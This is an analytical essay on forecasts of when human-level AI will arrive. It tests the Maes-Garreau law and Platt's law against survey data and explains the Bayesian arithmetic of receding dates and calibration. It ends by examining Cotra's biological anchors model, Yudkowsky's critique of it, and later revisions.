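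Some predictions would fall in that window by chance. If all 55 had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and the thirty years after expected death, about ten would have landed within five years of it. Some lay outside that sixty-year range, so chance would produce slightly fewer, but twelve is still only a small excess. The result rules out the strong reading as a description of most forecasters, though a few may still date AI by their own deaths.

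The window also includes dates after the forecaster's expected death, which would be too late for someone who hopes AI will save them. In Sotala's list, six of the 37 gaps are within five years of expected death. One of those six dates comes before the expected death, two fall in the same year and three come after it.

A wider window gives the strong reading slightly more support. Nine of the 37 predicted dates fall in the year of the forecaster's expected death or the ten years before it, compared with five in the ten years after. That difference could easily arise by chance. The dates range from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after, with a median of two years after. The median is close to expected death only because predictions of AI decades earlier balance predictions of it long afterwards.

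AI Impacts instead compared forecasters' ages with how far off they predicted AI to be, and found a correlation of −0.017. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but the relationship is negligible. This result is relevant only to the strong reading. People who always say "twenty years" would also produce a correlation of about zero, and most of them would still fit the weak reading.

A correlation near zero is weak evidence against the strong reading if that reading would also produce a small correlation in such scattered data. Suppose forecasters' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and their dates scatter around expected death with a standard deviation of 26 years, like the horizons in the database. The correlation would then be about −0.4, and around sixty predictions would be enough to detect it. But if AI Impacts included the prediction for the year 3012, that entry alone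 would shrink the expected correlation to about −0.1, which is too weak to detect. The counts of dates near death are better evidence against the strong reading, because a prediction a thousand years out adds only one more miss to them.

AI Impacts allows that some other effect could be masking the law. For example, older researchers who lived through the failures of earlier decades might have become more cautious, which would lengthen their horizons. To completely mask the effect expected under the strong reading, caution would have to lengthen the horizon with each year of age by about as much as the approach of death shortens it. An exact cancellation would be quite a coincidence, and any bunching of dates near death would then be accidental.

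### Age and seniority among AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of the database's problems, because the researchers answer the same question at about the same time. None of the published surveys tests the law adequately, but two come close enough to be useful.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then ran a regression to see whether a researcher's horizon depended on gender, citations, region, question wording or seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD.

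Seniority made no detectable difference to the horizons researchers gave. Those who were one standard deviation more senior gave horizons about 10% longer, but the margin of error ran from about 15% shorter to 42% longer (p = 0.47). Under the strong reading in the table above, moving from age 35 to 45 shortens the horizon by 23%. An age difference of five years would shorten it by only about 12%, which is within the margin of error. The median career among respondents was six years, so most of them were probably young and close together in age. Such a sample provides little evidence about people in their sixties and seventies, for whom the strong reading's prediction is most distinctive.

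Region mattered far more. As a group, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. A 35-year-old researcher would be 109 by then. The North American figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the weak reading too, although it averages widely differing forecasts and some of the respondents surely expected to live to see it.

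Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the exercise with researchers surveyed mostly in late 2019. The researchers forecast when machines would collectively be able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The study used years since a researcher's first degree as a proxy for age. This tracks age more closely than PhD seniority does, because people start PhDs at different ages.

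This time the estimate was in the direction the law predicts. Among 289 respondents, the coefficient for age was −0.089, with a standard error of 0.077. On what appears to be the same scale as the 2016 regression, that means horizons about 9% shorter for people one standard deviation older, with a margin of error from about 21% shorter to 6% longer. The result is not statistically significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons, and the coefficient shrank to −0.070 once the regression included question wording and other factors. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to mention that none of their significant results would survive such a correction.

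The two estimates have opposite signs, and both are compatible with no effect. Neither is precise enough to rule out a modest tendency for older researchers to give earlier dates.

Later rounds were much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 responses. It reports answers by seniority for the risk of extremely bad outcomes but not for arrival dates, so the breakdown can't show whether older respondents expected AI sooner. Of those who had worked in their field for at least five years, 54% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 48% of those with at least twenty years.

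The anonymised answers from 2023 that AI Impacts has released may allow a better test. They include 1,714 on the date of high-level machine intelligence, enough to distinguish even a correlation of 0.05 between seniority and horizon from chance. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a further survey round, which could provide a check. Years in a field would still be an imperfect substitute for age, and few conference authors are old enough for their expected death to be near.

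Newer collections of public predictions are less helpful. At the end of 2025 the blogger jessicata compiled a list of predictions made that year, grouped by the date they referred to. She calls it a "convenience sample", and it doesn't include the forecasters' ages. The predicted events range from full automation of remote work to a feature film made with AI. One reader thought that older people, usually with a research background, tended to give later dates. If true, that would be the reverse of the strong reading, but the cause could equally be a difference between researchers and company executives.

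The list does show that the weak reading means little when horizons are short. Many people on it expect very large effects from AI by 2030. With a horizon of five years and a lifespan of 80, everyone aged 75 or younger fits the weak reading automatically. Short horizons also fit the strong reading poorly, because a 40-year-old forecaster who expects AI in five years has placed it decades before their death.

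### Mind uploading and the wish to escape death

These tests may have covered the wrong technology if, as AI Impacts suggests, the law fits uploading and the Singularity better than human-level AI. There is little evidence about uploading, since the data behind Maes's plot are gone. Kelly's count covered the Singularity, where the motive should also be strong, but only half of his forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. Under the same assumption, about 73% of the people on Sotala's list expected human-level AI in time. If the hope of rescue led people to predict earlier dates, the share should have been higher for the Singularity. The comparison is rough, since Kelly's collection reached back more than fifty years and may have contained a different mix of ages, but it doesn't support AI Impacts's suggestion.

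A fair test would ask people of different ages to predict when uploading and human-level AI will arrive. If the hope of escaping death influences predictions, older people should give earlier dates for uploading than younger people. They should also give earlier dates for human-level AI if they believe it would quickly lead to uploading, but not otherwise.

AI Impacts counts the law's apparent failure as evidence that wishes don't strongly shape AI predictions. It suggests also checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society expect it sooner. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers who expected better long-run effects did not give noticeably earlier dates. The coefficient on expected effects in their fullest regression was −0.028, far from statistically significant. This is some evidence against wishful thinking in general, though a researcher can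 expect AI to benefit humanity without expecting it to save them personally.

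## What a receding date does and does not prove

Neither age nor the wish to escape death explains much about the dates people give for human-level AI. The older complaint is that the date keeps receding. A careful forecaster can also produce a drift rate of 1, so it doesn't prove that forecasters never learn. If years pass without human-level AI and she learns nothing else, she has to move her median date later, sometimes by more than a year per year. AI Impacts similarly points out that some reasonable forecasts still put AI the same number of years away after time has passed, so similar horizons in different decades are weaker evidence of error than they seem.

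### How far the date moves when nothing happens

Someone who rolls a die until a six comes up has roughly an even chance of success within four rolls. After ten failures the figure is still about four, because the die has no memory. Human-level AI would be similar if every year brought the same known chance of it:

median wait = ln 2 ÷ yearly chance

A constant chance of 3.5% a year gives a median wait of about 20 years (ln 2 / 0.035 ≈ 19.8), and the median wait is still about 20 years a decade later. Ben, the invented forecaster who said 2040 in 2020 and 2050 in 2030, could have reasoned this way.

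The date moves more slowly if a forecaster is certain AI will arrive within 40 years and thinks each of those years is equally likely. Her median is 20 years away at first. After ten years without AI, 30 possible years remain, so her median is now 15 years away. Her date has moved five years in ten, a drift rate of 0.5.

It moves faster if the forecaster doesn't know the yearly chance, because every year without AI then suggests that the chance is low. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a formula for this situation. If an event has not happened in *T* years of waiting, the chance that it stays away for another *t* years is

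*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

This equals one half when *t* equals *T*, so the median wait is as long as the time already waited. After 20 years the forecaster expects to wait 20 more, and after 30 years, 30 more, so her predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes.

Sevilla and Erdil wanted to fix Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that the next trial succeeds given the past record. The result depends on what counts as a trial. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while a colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil's own formula gives one half for any unit of time.

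Finally, a forecaster may be nearly sure of the date. Suppose her probabilities form a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years. She did not expect AI in the 2020s, so its absence by 2030 moves her median by less than two months.

The table compares the four forecasters, who in 2020 all give 2040 as their median. The unknown-chance forecaster assumes that people have already been trying for 20 years by 2020.

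| What the forecaster believes in 2020 | Median date in 2030 | Drift rate | Chance of AI by 2040, judged in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, constant yearly chance | 2050 | 1 | 29% |
| Equal chances over 40 years | 2045 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Constant but unknown yearly chance | 2060 | 2 | 25% |
| Narrow bell curve around 2040 | 2040 | about 0 | 49% |

Ben's horizon can stay constant only if he doesn't know when AI will arrive but is so sure of the yearly chance that ten years without AI don't lower his estimate. This combination is odd, because most people who are unsure of the date must also be unsure of the chance, and they should lengthen their horizons as they wait. If their horizon stays at twenty years for decades, it is shorter than they can justify, unless news of progress has offset the effect of waiting.

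People handle receding dates sensibly in ordinary life. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, told 350 undergraduates how long something had lasted, or how much money a film had made, and asked them to predict the total. They compared the answers with the best possible median predictions, which they calculated from real data. The best prediction of a person's lifespan hardly changes while the person is young. The best prediction of a film's takings is about 1.5 times the amount so far, and the best prediction of a pharaoh's reign is the time already reigned plus a constant.

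By their formula, that constant is about six and a half years, whether the pharaoh has ruled for three years or for twenty. The expected end of his reign therefore correctly moves one year later with each year he rules. The students were also right to add a roughly constant amount, but theirs was too large. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another group how long a typical reign lasted, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a constant of about twelve years.

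Each student made only one prediction about each subject, so the experiment compared different people and didn't test whether anyone revises a forecast properly. A reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, conjectured that the accuracy came mainly from averaging over many people.

The reasonable drift rate for AI depends on the remaining obstacles. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning steady work and money, from "insight", meaning ideas that nobody has had yet. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Predicted release dates for video games, for example, tend to be optimistic but not absurd. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to estimate when someone will solve a famous problem.

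A forecaster who expects AI once computers reach a certain power is relying on steady progress, so she should give a narrow range of dates that doesn't move as time passes. If her date recedes by a year every year even though hardware has improved on schedule, it can't have come from the argument she gives. If a forecaster is instead waiting for an unknown insight, her date can recede without contradicting her argument.

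### How much decades of failure should count

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth project, and afterwards heard only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

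After 64 years of research without success up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson thought this was much too high, because the rule assumes that the first year of research had a 50% chance of success. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version has the same weakness and gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

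Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which lowers the figure for 2036 to 4%. By his formula, the isolated forecaster would have had a median wait of about 300 years in 1956 and about 364 years in 2020. That is a drift rate of 2, the same as under Laplace's rule. But the chance she gave the coming year would have fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, whereas under Laplace's rule it would have fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. The drift rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much a forecaster has learned from failure.

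For this reason Davidson held that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. Anyone who put that chance below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Muehlhauser and Salamon reached a compatible result in a 2012 passage quoted in the online edition of Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. But those 56 years provide almost no evidence about whether the technology will take 200 years or two million.

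Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. When Davidson counted researcher-years instead, his central figure for 2036 doubled to 8%, and when he counted the computing power used in AI research, it rose to 15%. Effort was growing quickly, so the next sixteen years would contain far more of it than sixteen earlier years. An investment boom can therefore bring a forecaster's date closer even if the forecaster knows nothing about what the new systems can do. Davidson weighted a range of methods by judgement to reach an overall estimate of 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out the actual state of AI, so these figures are only a starting point for a forecast.

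### The chance for a fixed year has to fall

Ben can defend moving his date from 2040 to 2050 only if he also becomes less confident about 2040. In 2020, he gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. In 2030 only ten years are left, and at 3.5% a year, the chance of AI arriving by 2040 is 29%.

The same adjustment applies to any forecast. Let *p* be the chance that a forecaster first gave to AI by some fixed year, and *q* the chance that she gave to AI by an earlier date. If that earlier date passes without AI and she has learned nothing else, then

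new chance = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

For Ben, *p* is 50% and *q* is 29%. The new chance is lower than *p* whenever *q* is above zero and *p* is below 100%. So Ben contradicts himself if he says in 2030 that AI is still twenty years off and also has an even chance of arriving by 2040.

Ben can consistently foresee a likely fall in his own probability. In 2020 he sees a 29% chance that AI will arrive by 2030, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it won't, which would lower the probability to 29%. The two outcomes average out to the 50% he started with. One reader of the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* pictured a river that may have a waterfall on it. Every mile without one lowers the estimate, even if there is a waterfall at the very end. A falling probability is therefore no sign that AI won't come.

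How quickly the chance of an event should fall as time passes without it depends on when the forecaster expected it. *Decay Functions*, a post about an automated forecasting system, contrasts a negotiated deal with a ceasefire. Negotiators tend to settle at the last moment, so a 70% chance of a deal should barely decline until the deadline is close. A ceasefire is most fragile at the start. If it had a 40% chance of collapsing in its first year and has held for six months, the chance that it collapses in the rest of the year might be 10% or lower. If the risk were constant throughout the year, that chance would be about 23%.

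Ana can fail this test too, although she looks more disciplined because she said 2040 in 2020 and still says 2040 in 2030. Suppose that in 2020 she gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Ten years without it should lower her chance for 2040 to 44% and move her median a little later. If her median hasn't moved, she must have seen encouraging progress, and one can ask her what it was. Surveys allow this check if they ask for the years by which AI has a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving, but a median alone is not enough.

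Most people find such adjustments hard. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about a traveller who waits for a bus at 11:30 p.m. Buses run every half hour, but only 60% of routes still operate so late. The bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight, if it comes at all. As the traveller waits, the chance of a bus by midnight falls:

| Time | Chance of a bus by midnight | Chance of a bus in the next five minutes |
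|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| 11:35 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 11:45 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| 11:55 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

As the wait goes on, a traveller should think it less likely that a bus will come at all, but more likely that one will come in the next minute. Similarly, a forecaster can consistently believe that AI is more likely to arrive in the coming year than it was in any previous year, and that its chance of arriving by 2040 has fallen.

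None of the 61 students gave the right set of numbers for this problem or for a matching one about a letter lost in a desk. In about a third of the answers, they left the overall chance unchanged. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" A forecaster who makes this mistake will keep giving AI a 50% chance by 2040 whatever year it is. The predicted date then stays fixed, which is the opposite of the constant-horizon pattern. A fixed date may therefore come from the same neglect of elapsed time that critics see in receding dates.

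Students did better when Falk and colleagues changed the desk to one with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of a new group answered correctly, because they could count the unopened, unlocked drawers as a share of all the drawers left. The same method works for the forecaster who spreads her chances over 40 years. Each year is a drawer, and the twenty after 2040 are locked. By 2030 she has opened ten and found nothing, so ten of the remaining thirty drawers are unlocked, or 33%.

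In the bus problem, the traveller's median estimate of the arrival time is 11:55 at 11:30 and has moved to midnight by 11:40. After that, the chance that any bus will come is below 50%, so there is no median. Someone who thinks that human-level AI may be impossible can reach the same point after a long enough wait, and will then stop naming a date. A collection of dated predictions therefore leaves such people out just as they become most pessimistic.

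### How many misses prove a forecaster wrong

A forecaster can pass the fixed-year test and still be badly wrong, because the test checks only whether her forecasts are consistent with each other. Calibration measures how well forecasts match what actually happens. If she is well calibrated, events she gives a 50% chance happen about half the time.

Suppose someone said in 1960, 1980 and 2000 that AI had an even chance of arriving within twenty years, and it did not arrive in any of those periods. If the stated chances were right, the probability of this was ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so the record is only weak evidence against the forecaster. If the forecaster had given AI a 90% chance each time, the probability would be 0.1%, which is too low to blame plausibly on bad luck.

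The probabilities can be multiplied because the three periods don't overlap. Each forecast starts when the last one has failed, so its 50% already takes the earlier failure into account. Someone who repeated "twenty years" every year from 1960 to 2000 would have made 41 forecasts, and all of them would have failed by 2020 for the same reason, that no AI had arrived. The probability would still be 12.5%. Adding more forecasters doesn't lower it either. If a hundred people said in 2000 that AI would arrive by 2020, their failures amount to one test of a shared belief.

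| Periods missed in a row | Probability if each forecast was an honest 50% | Probability if each was an honest 90% | Time needed for 20-year forecasts | Time needed for 2-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 20 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 40 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 60 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.001% | 100 years | 10 years |

At the usual 5% significance level, rejecting a forecaster's claim requires five missed medians in a row. That takes a century with a twenty-year horizon, longer than the field of AI has existed, but only a decade with a two-year horizon. Short forecasts can therefore be tested sooner, though they may be no more accurate than long ones.

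The strength of this evidence also depends on which forecasts are compared. A sceptic who in 1960 gave AI a 1% chance of arriving each year would have put the chance of no AI by 2020 at 55%. That is about four times the 12.5% from the forecaster who gave even chances each time, so sixty years without AI favour the sceptic by about four to one. Against the forecaster who was 90% sure each time, they favour the sceptic by about 550 to one.

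Early predictors seldom said how sure they were. Simon's claim that machines would be capable of any human work "within twenty years" sounds far more confident than an even chance, but he attached no number to it. Critics who treat the failures of the 1960s as proof of incompetence have to assume something like 90% confidence, which would make the misses close to conclusive. Armstrong reduced each prediction in his database to a median, which in effect assumes 50% confidence, and at that level the same misses are unremarkable.

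Forecasts of many separate events give a quicker answer. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that experts had given for a list of AI milestones, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series. The dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, as one would hope of median forecasts. The milestones are not fully independent tests, because one burst of progress can bring several forward together, and each is far narrower than human-level AI. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that AI experts are optimistic about everything.

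### Why forecasters might keep the same distance

If arithmetic alone can make a predicted date recede, a receding date can't show that forecasters are biased. The proposed biases need separate evidence, and each would produce a different pattern in who gives which dates.

Lack of feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala stress, is the least controversial explanation. It can explain why poor forecasts survive and why experts disagree so widely, but not why the most common answer is twenty years rather than five or eighty. If lack of feedback is the problem, forecasts of nearby milestones should be better than forecasts of distant ones, and people should get better at forecasting the nearby ones with practice.

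A forecaster who wants credit without being proved wrong before retirement would tie the predicted date to the end of their career. They should keep roughly the same date for life, with a drift rate near 0. The date would recede only in the pooled record, as younger forecasters, who will retire later, replaced older ones. The motive should also disappear when the forecaster is anonymous or has already retired.

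A forecaster's wish for safe credit could be used to explain almost any horizon. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, asked participants which date would best serve a self-interested forecaster, and whether it would really be twenty years away. The question was meant to guard against finding a motive for whatever people happen to predict. One participant replied that economists face similar incentives but rarely look more than five years ahead. Economists gain by making many short-term forecasts, because they can draw attention to the ones that came true and a few wrong ones do them little harm. If the same motive leads to five years in economics and twenty in AI, it doesn't explain either number. AI Impacts considers the evidence for this motive weak.

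Muehlhauser suspects that people fall back on 10 to 50 years when they have no real idea, a habit that involves no self-interest. Anything under ten years may feel too soon without a clear path to the technology, and more than fifty may feel overconfident without a specific obstacle to name. People who settle in between would settle there again if asked a decade later. Under this explanation, individuals, and not only the pooled record, should have a drift rate near 1. The horizon should also be similar for unrelated technologies. Muehlhauser proposed to check this with old forecasts of space flight, intercontinental missiles, self-driving cars and quantum computers.

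Two observations fit his idea. First, when he persuaded people that part of their reasoning about AI was wrong, their overall date rarely changed, which suggests that the reasoning had not produced the date. Second, instead of asking for a date, the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Many said about 5%, and the answers implied a wait of around 200 years, far longer than researchers give when asked for a year. But Hanson's sample was small and informal, and the 200-year estimate depends on progress continuing at the same rate.

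Publication bias could produce the pattern without any forecaster changing their mind. Suppose people's predicted dates for AI are spread evenly from 1980 to 2080, nobody revises them, and publishers print only those that fall within the next thirty years. In 1980 the printed dates run from 1980 to 2010, with a median of 1995. In 2010 they run from 2010 to 2040, with a median of 2025, so the median has receded by one year per year.

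If this filter matters, surveys should give later dates than public statements by similar people. In a rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the survey dates were 0 to 23 years later. Researchers also face pressure in the other direction. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson observed that his colleagues remembered past failed predictions and tried to stay respectable, for example by concentrating on "weak AI", programs with narrow abilities. That caution should lengthen horizons after a well-known failure, and horizons should shorten again as memories fade.

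Commercial interest should favour much earlier dates than any of these. A founder who is raising money gains little by predicting a technology that is decades away. The most useful date is a few years away at every funding round. If this incentive affects predictions, company heads would give earlier dates than people with the same technical knowledge and nothing to sell, and would keep those dates a few years away as time passes. But company heads also see unreleased systems, so they may have better information. If that explains their short horizons, their predicted dates should stay the same or move earlier.

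Repeated short forecasts can also come from an honest mistake. If AI still hasn't arrived in 2045, and the forecaster with the narrow bell curve around 2040 keeps the same curve, her median is now 2047. In 2050 it will be 2051. She will say "a year or two" every year, much as the fundraiser does. But her original forecast gave only a 2% chance of AI not arriving by 2050, so by then she should have given up the curve.

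## Model-based forecasts and the thirty-year objection

Forecasts that calculate the date of human-level AI from computing power ought to avoid the constant-horizon pattern. The forecaster has to state the inputs, so other people can see which of them changed if the date moves, whereas a forecaster relying on intuition can move the date without giving a reason. The calculated date also should not recede as long as hardware improves on schedule. The best-known model of this kind comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used the human brain to estimate how much computation AI would need. Her median date was about thirty years away, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI took as a sign that her forecast still followed the pattern.

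### Dates calculated from computing power

The simplest calculation needs three numbers: how much computation the brain does, how much the best computers do now, and how long computers take to double in speed.

years to wait = log₂(computation needed ÷ computation available) × doubling time

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec used the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and they reached it in 2008.

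Even a large error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation changes the forecast date only slightly. If computers double in speed every year, a brain that needs a thousand times more computation than he thought delays the date by only ten years. The weak point was an assumption that the formula left out, that people with enough computation would know how to turn it into intelligence.

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the horizons of three such forecasts as 22 years for Moravec, 30 for Vernor Vinge and 22 for Ray Kurzweil. His arithmetic is right, but the dates refer to different things. The table lists them with other dates that Yudkowsky and his readers quote from the same forecasters.

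| Forecaster | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-level power in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Up to 22 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-level power in a $1,000 computer | 2030 | 42 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines surpass people in every important way | Within 50 years | Up to 50 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Brain-level power in a $1,000 computer | 2023 | 22 |
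| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 to 2055 | 30 to 35 |

Moravec's date of 2010 was for a supercomputer, while Kurzweil's date of 2023, given thirteen years later, was for a machine that an ordinary person could buy. Comparing those two dates gives a drift rate of exactly 1. But Moravec's date for the cheap machine was 2030, so for the same target the date moved seven years earlier, a drift rate of about −0.5, even though Kurzweil thought the brain needed 2,000 times as much computation as Moravec had estimated.

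Moravec's predicted date for strong AI is also uncertain. Yudkowsky treats it as 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, thought Moravec had meant something more like 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars. Another reader pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would put the date at 2028.

### The biological anchors report

Moravec asked when a computer could run a program as demanding as a brain. In modern machine learning, developers must first train the program by having it attempt a task an enormous number of times, which takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Cotra estimated how much computation that training would take. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined her target, transformative AI, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every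 two and a half years instead of every 25.

Karnofsky summarises the calculation for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking. The training would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms bring the cost down, while a growing economy and a growing AI industry raise the amount a developer can spend. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the cost no longer exceeds that amount.

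Cotra repeated this with several biological estimates, or anchors. They ranged from the computation one person's brain does between birth and adulthood to the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average. Karnofsky gives the result as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

### Did the model land on thirty years by accident?

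Yudkowsky's main objection, which is separate from the thirty-year one, was that the first human-level AI will use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's consumption doesn't indicate how much the AI will need. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation needed depends on how much people know about building AI, and nobody can plot that knowledge on a graph.

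Yudkowsky's essay cites Platt's law, the saying that AI is always thirty years off, as evidence of bias. The essay is a dialogue with invented versions of his opponents. When the Open Philanthropy character explains that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, Yudkowsky's character replies that he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the customary thirty years so exactly. If the evidence allows a wide range for each input, a modeller can choose reasonable-looking values and still unintentionally arrive at the date that felt right beforehand.

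The match is less exact than Yudkowsky suggests. He used a median of 2050, which is thirty years from 2020, but Karnofsky's summary gives 2055 and Alexander later gave 2053. A horizon of 33 or 35 years is still close enough to raise the suspicion. Suppose an unbiased model had a one in five chance of giving a horizon of 25 to 35 years, while a modeller drawn towards a respectable number would nearly always give one in that range. The match would then favour bias by about five to one. That is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show which input is biased or what date an unbiased model would give.

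Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He read the report as setting a soft upper limit on the arrival date. He argued that once someone can afford the brute-force method, somebody will probably use it or find a cheaper one, so a new approach to AI would make the date earlier without refuting the estimate. Cotra had made a similar argument in the report, but she treated her median as a central estimate because other considerations suggested a later date.

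On Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that people who used the report came to very different conclusions. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people whose medians were fifteen years or less, so the method doesn't force anyone to predict thirty years. But this spread also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because a framework that yields anything from fifteen years to forty leaves the date to the user's judgement. Karnofsky added that he and Cotra both tended to adjust their estimates conservatively, since the burden of proof lay with anyone predicting such a large change. Such an adjustment pulls a forecast towards what most people find reasonable, even when the forecaster makes it openly.

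He also argued that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he expected, then Moravec's forecast looks impressive compared with the common intuition in 1988 that nothing like it was close. The argument is valid but depends on the date in dispute, so someone who expects AI in 2150 can't accept it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Platt's law was true. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, drew the thirty-year line on a chart of past predictions and judged the law "pretty much empirically validated" by the standards of a half-joking rule. Karnofsky thought a proper trend line would lie some way from the thirty-year line. Alexander found that the average predicted date had moved by roughly a year per year between 1960 and 2022, but had not obviously done so since 1980. Barnett's data came from AI Impacts' collection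 of public predictions, which has few early entries.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how much the law mattered. One called it a crux, because if forecasters had usually said ten years or sixty, there would be less reason to suspect that a hunch had shaped Cotra's inputs. Another replied that every serious argument in the essay would hold without it. Yudkowsky mentions Platt only six times in some 20,000 words, and when his character makes the remark about tunable parameters, the Open Philanthropy character rebukes him. The second reader is right about the case against using biology, which does not depend on Platt. But the charge that Cotra's inputs drifted towards a comfortable answer needs evidence that thirty years was that answer.

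Applying the same method to data from earlier years would test the constant-horizon pattern directly. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character says that the method would also have given about 2050 in earlier years, which would mean a drift rate of 0. Yudkowsky answers that anyone can find a rule that fits the past once they know what happened. He has a point, since few people in 1990 expected training to need so much more computation than running the finished program. Karnofsky likewise doubted that he and Cotra would have made similar estimates in 1990, because they would not have had the information.

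### Which inputs were wrong

*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) records that Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in two years, a drift rate of −5. Her horizon fell from thirty years to eighteen, whereas under Platt's law her median would have moved to 2052.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had moved her forecast ten years earlier, citing surprisingly fast progress and the possibility of training AI on short tasks, which takes less compute. Part of the shift came from a less demanding definition of "transformative".

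Four years later, Alexander (2026) reviewed the model's inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a 2025 comparison in which John Crox checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had been close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, where they expected efficiency to improve about 1.3-fold a year and it improved about threefold.

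Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress would be slower on a task as broad as transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

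Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. The table shows a simplified calculation of how long that would take at different constant growth rates.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
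| Same, but algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Same, but algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Epoch's figures throughout | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

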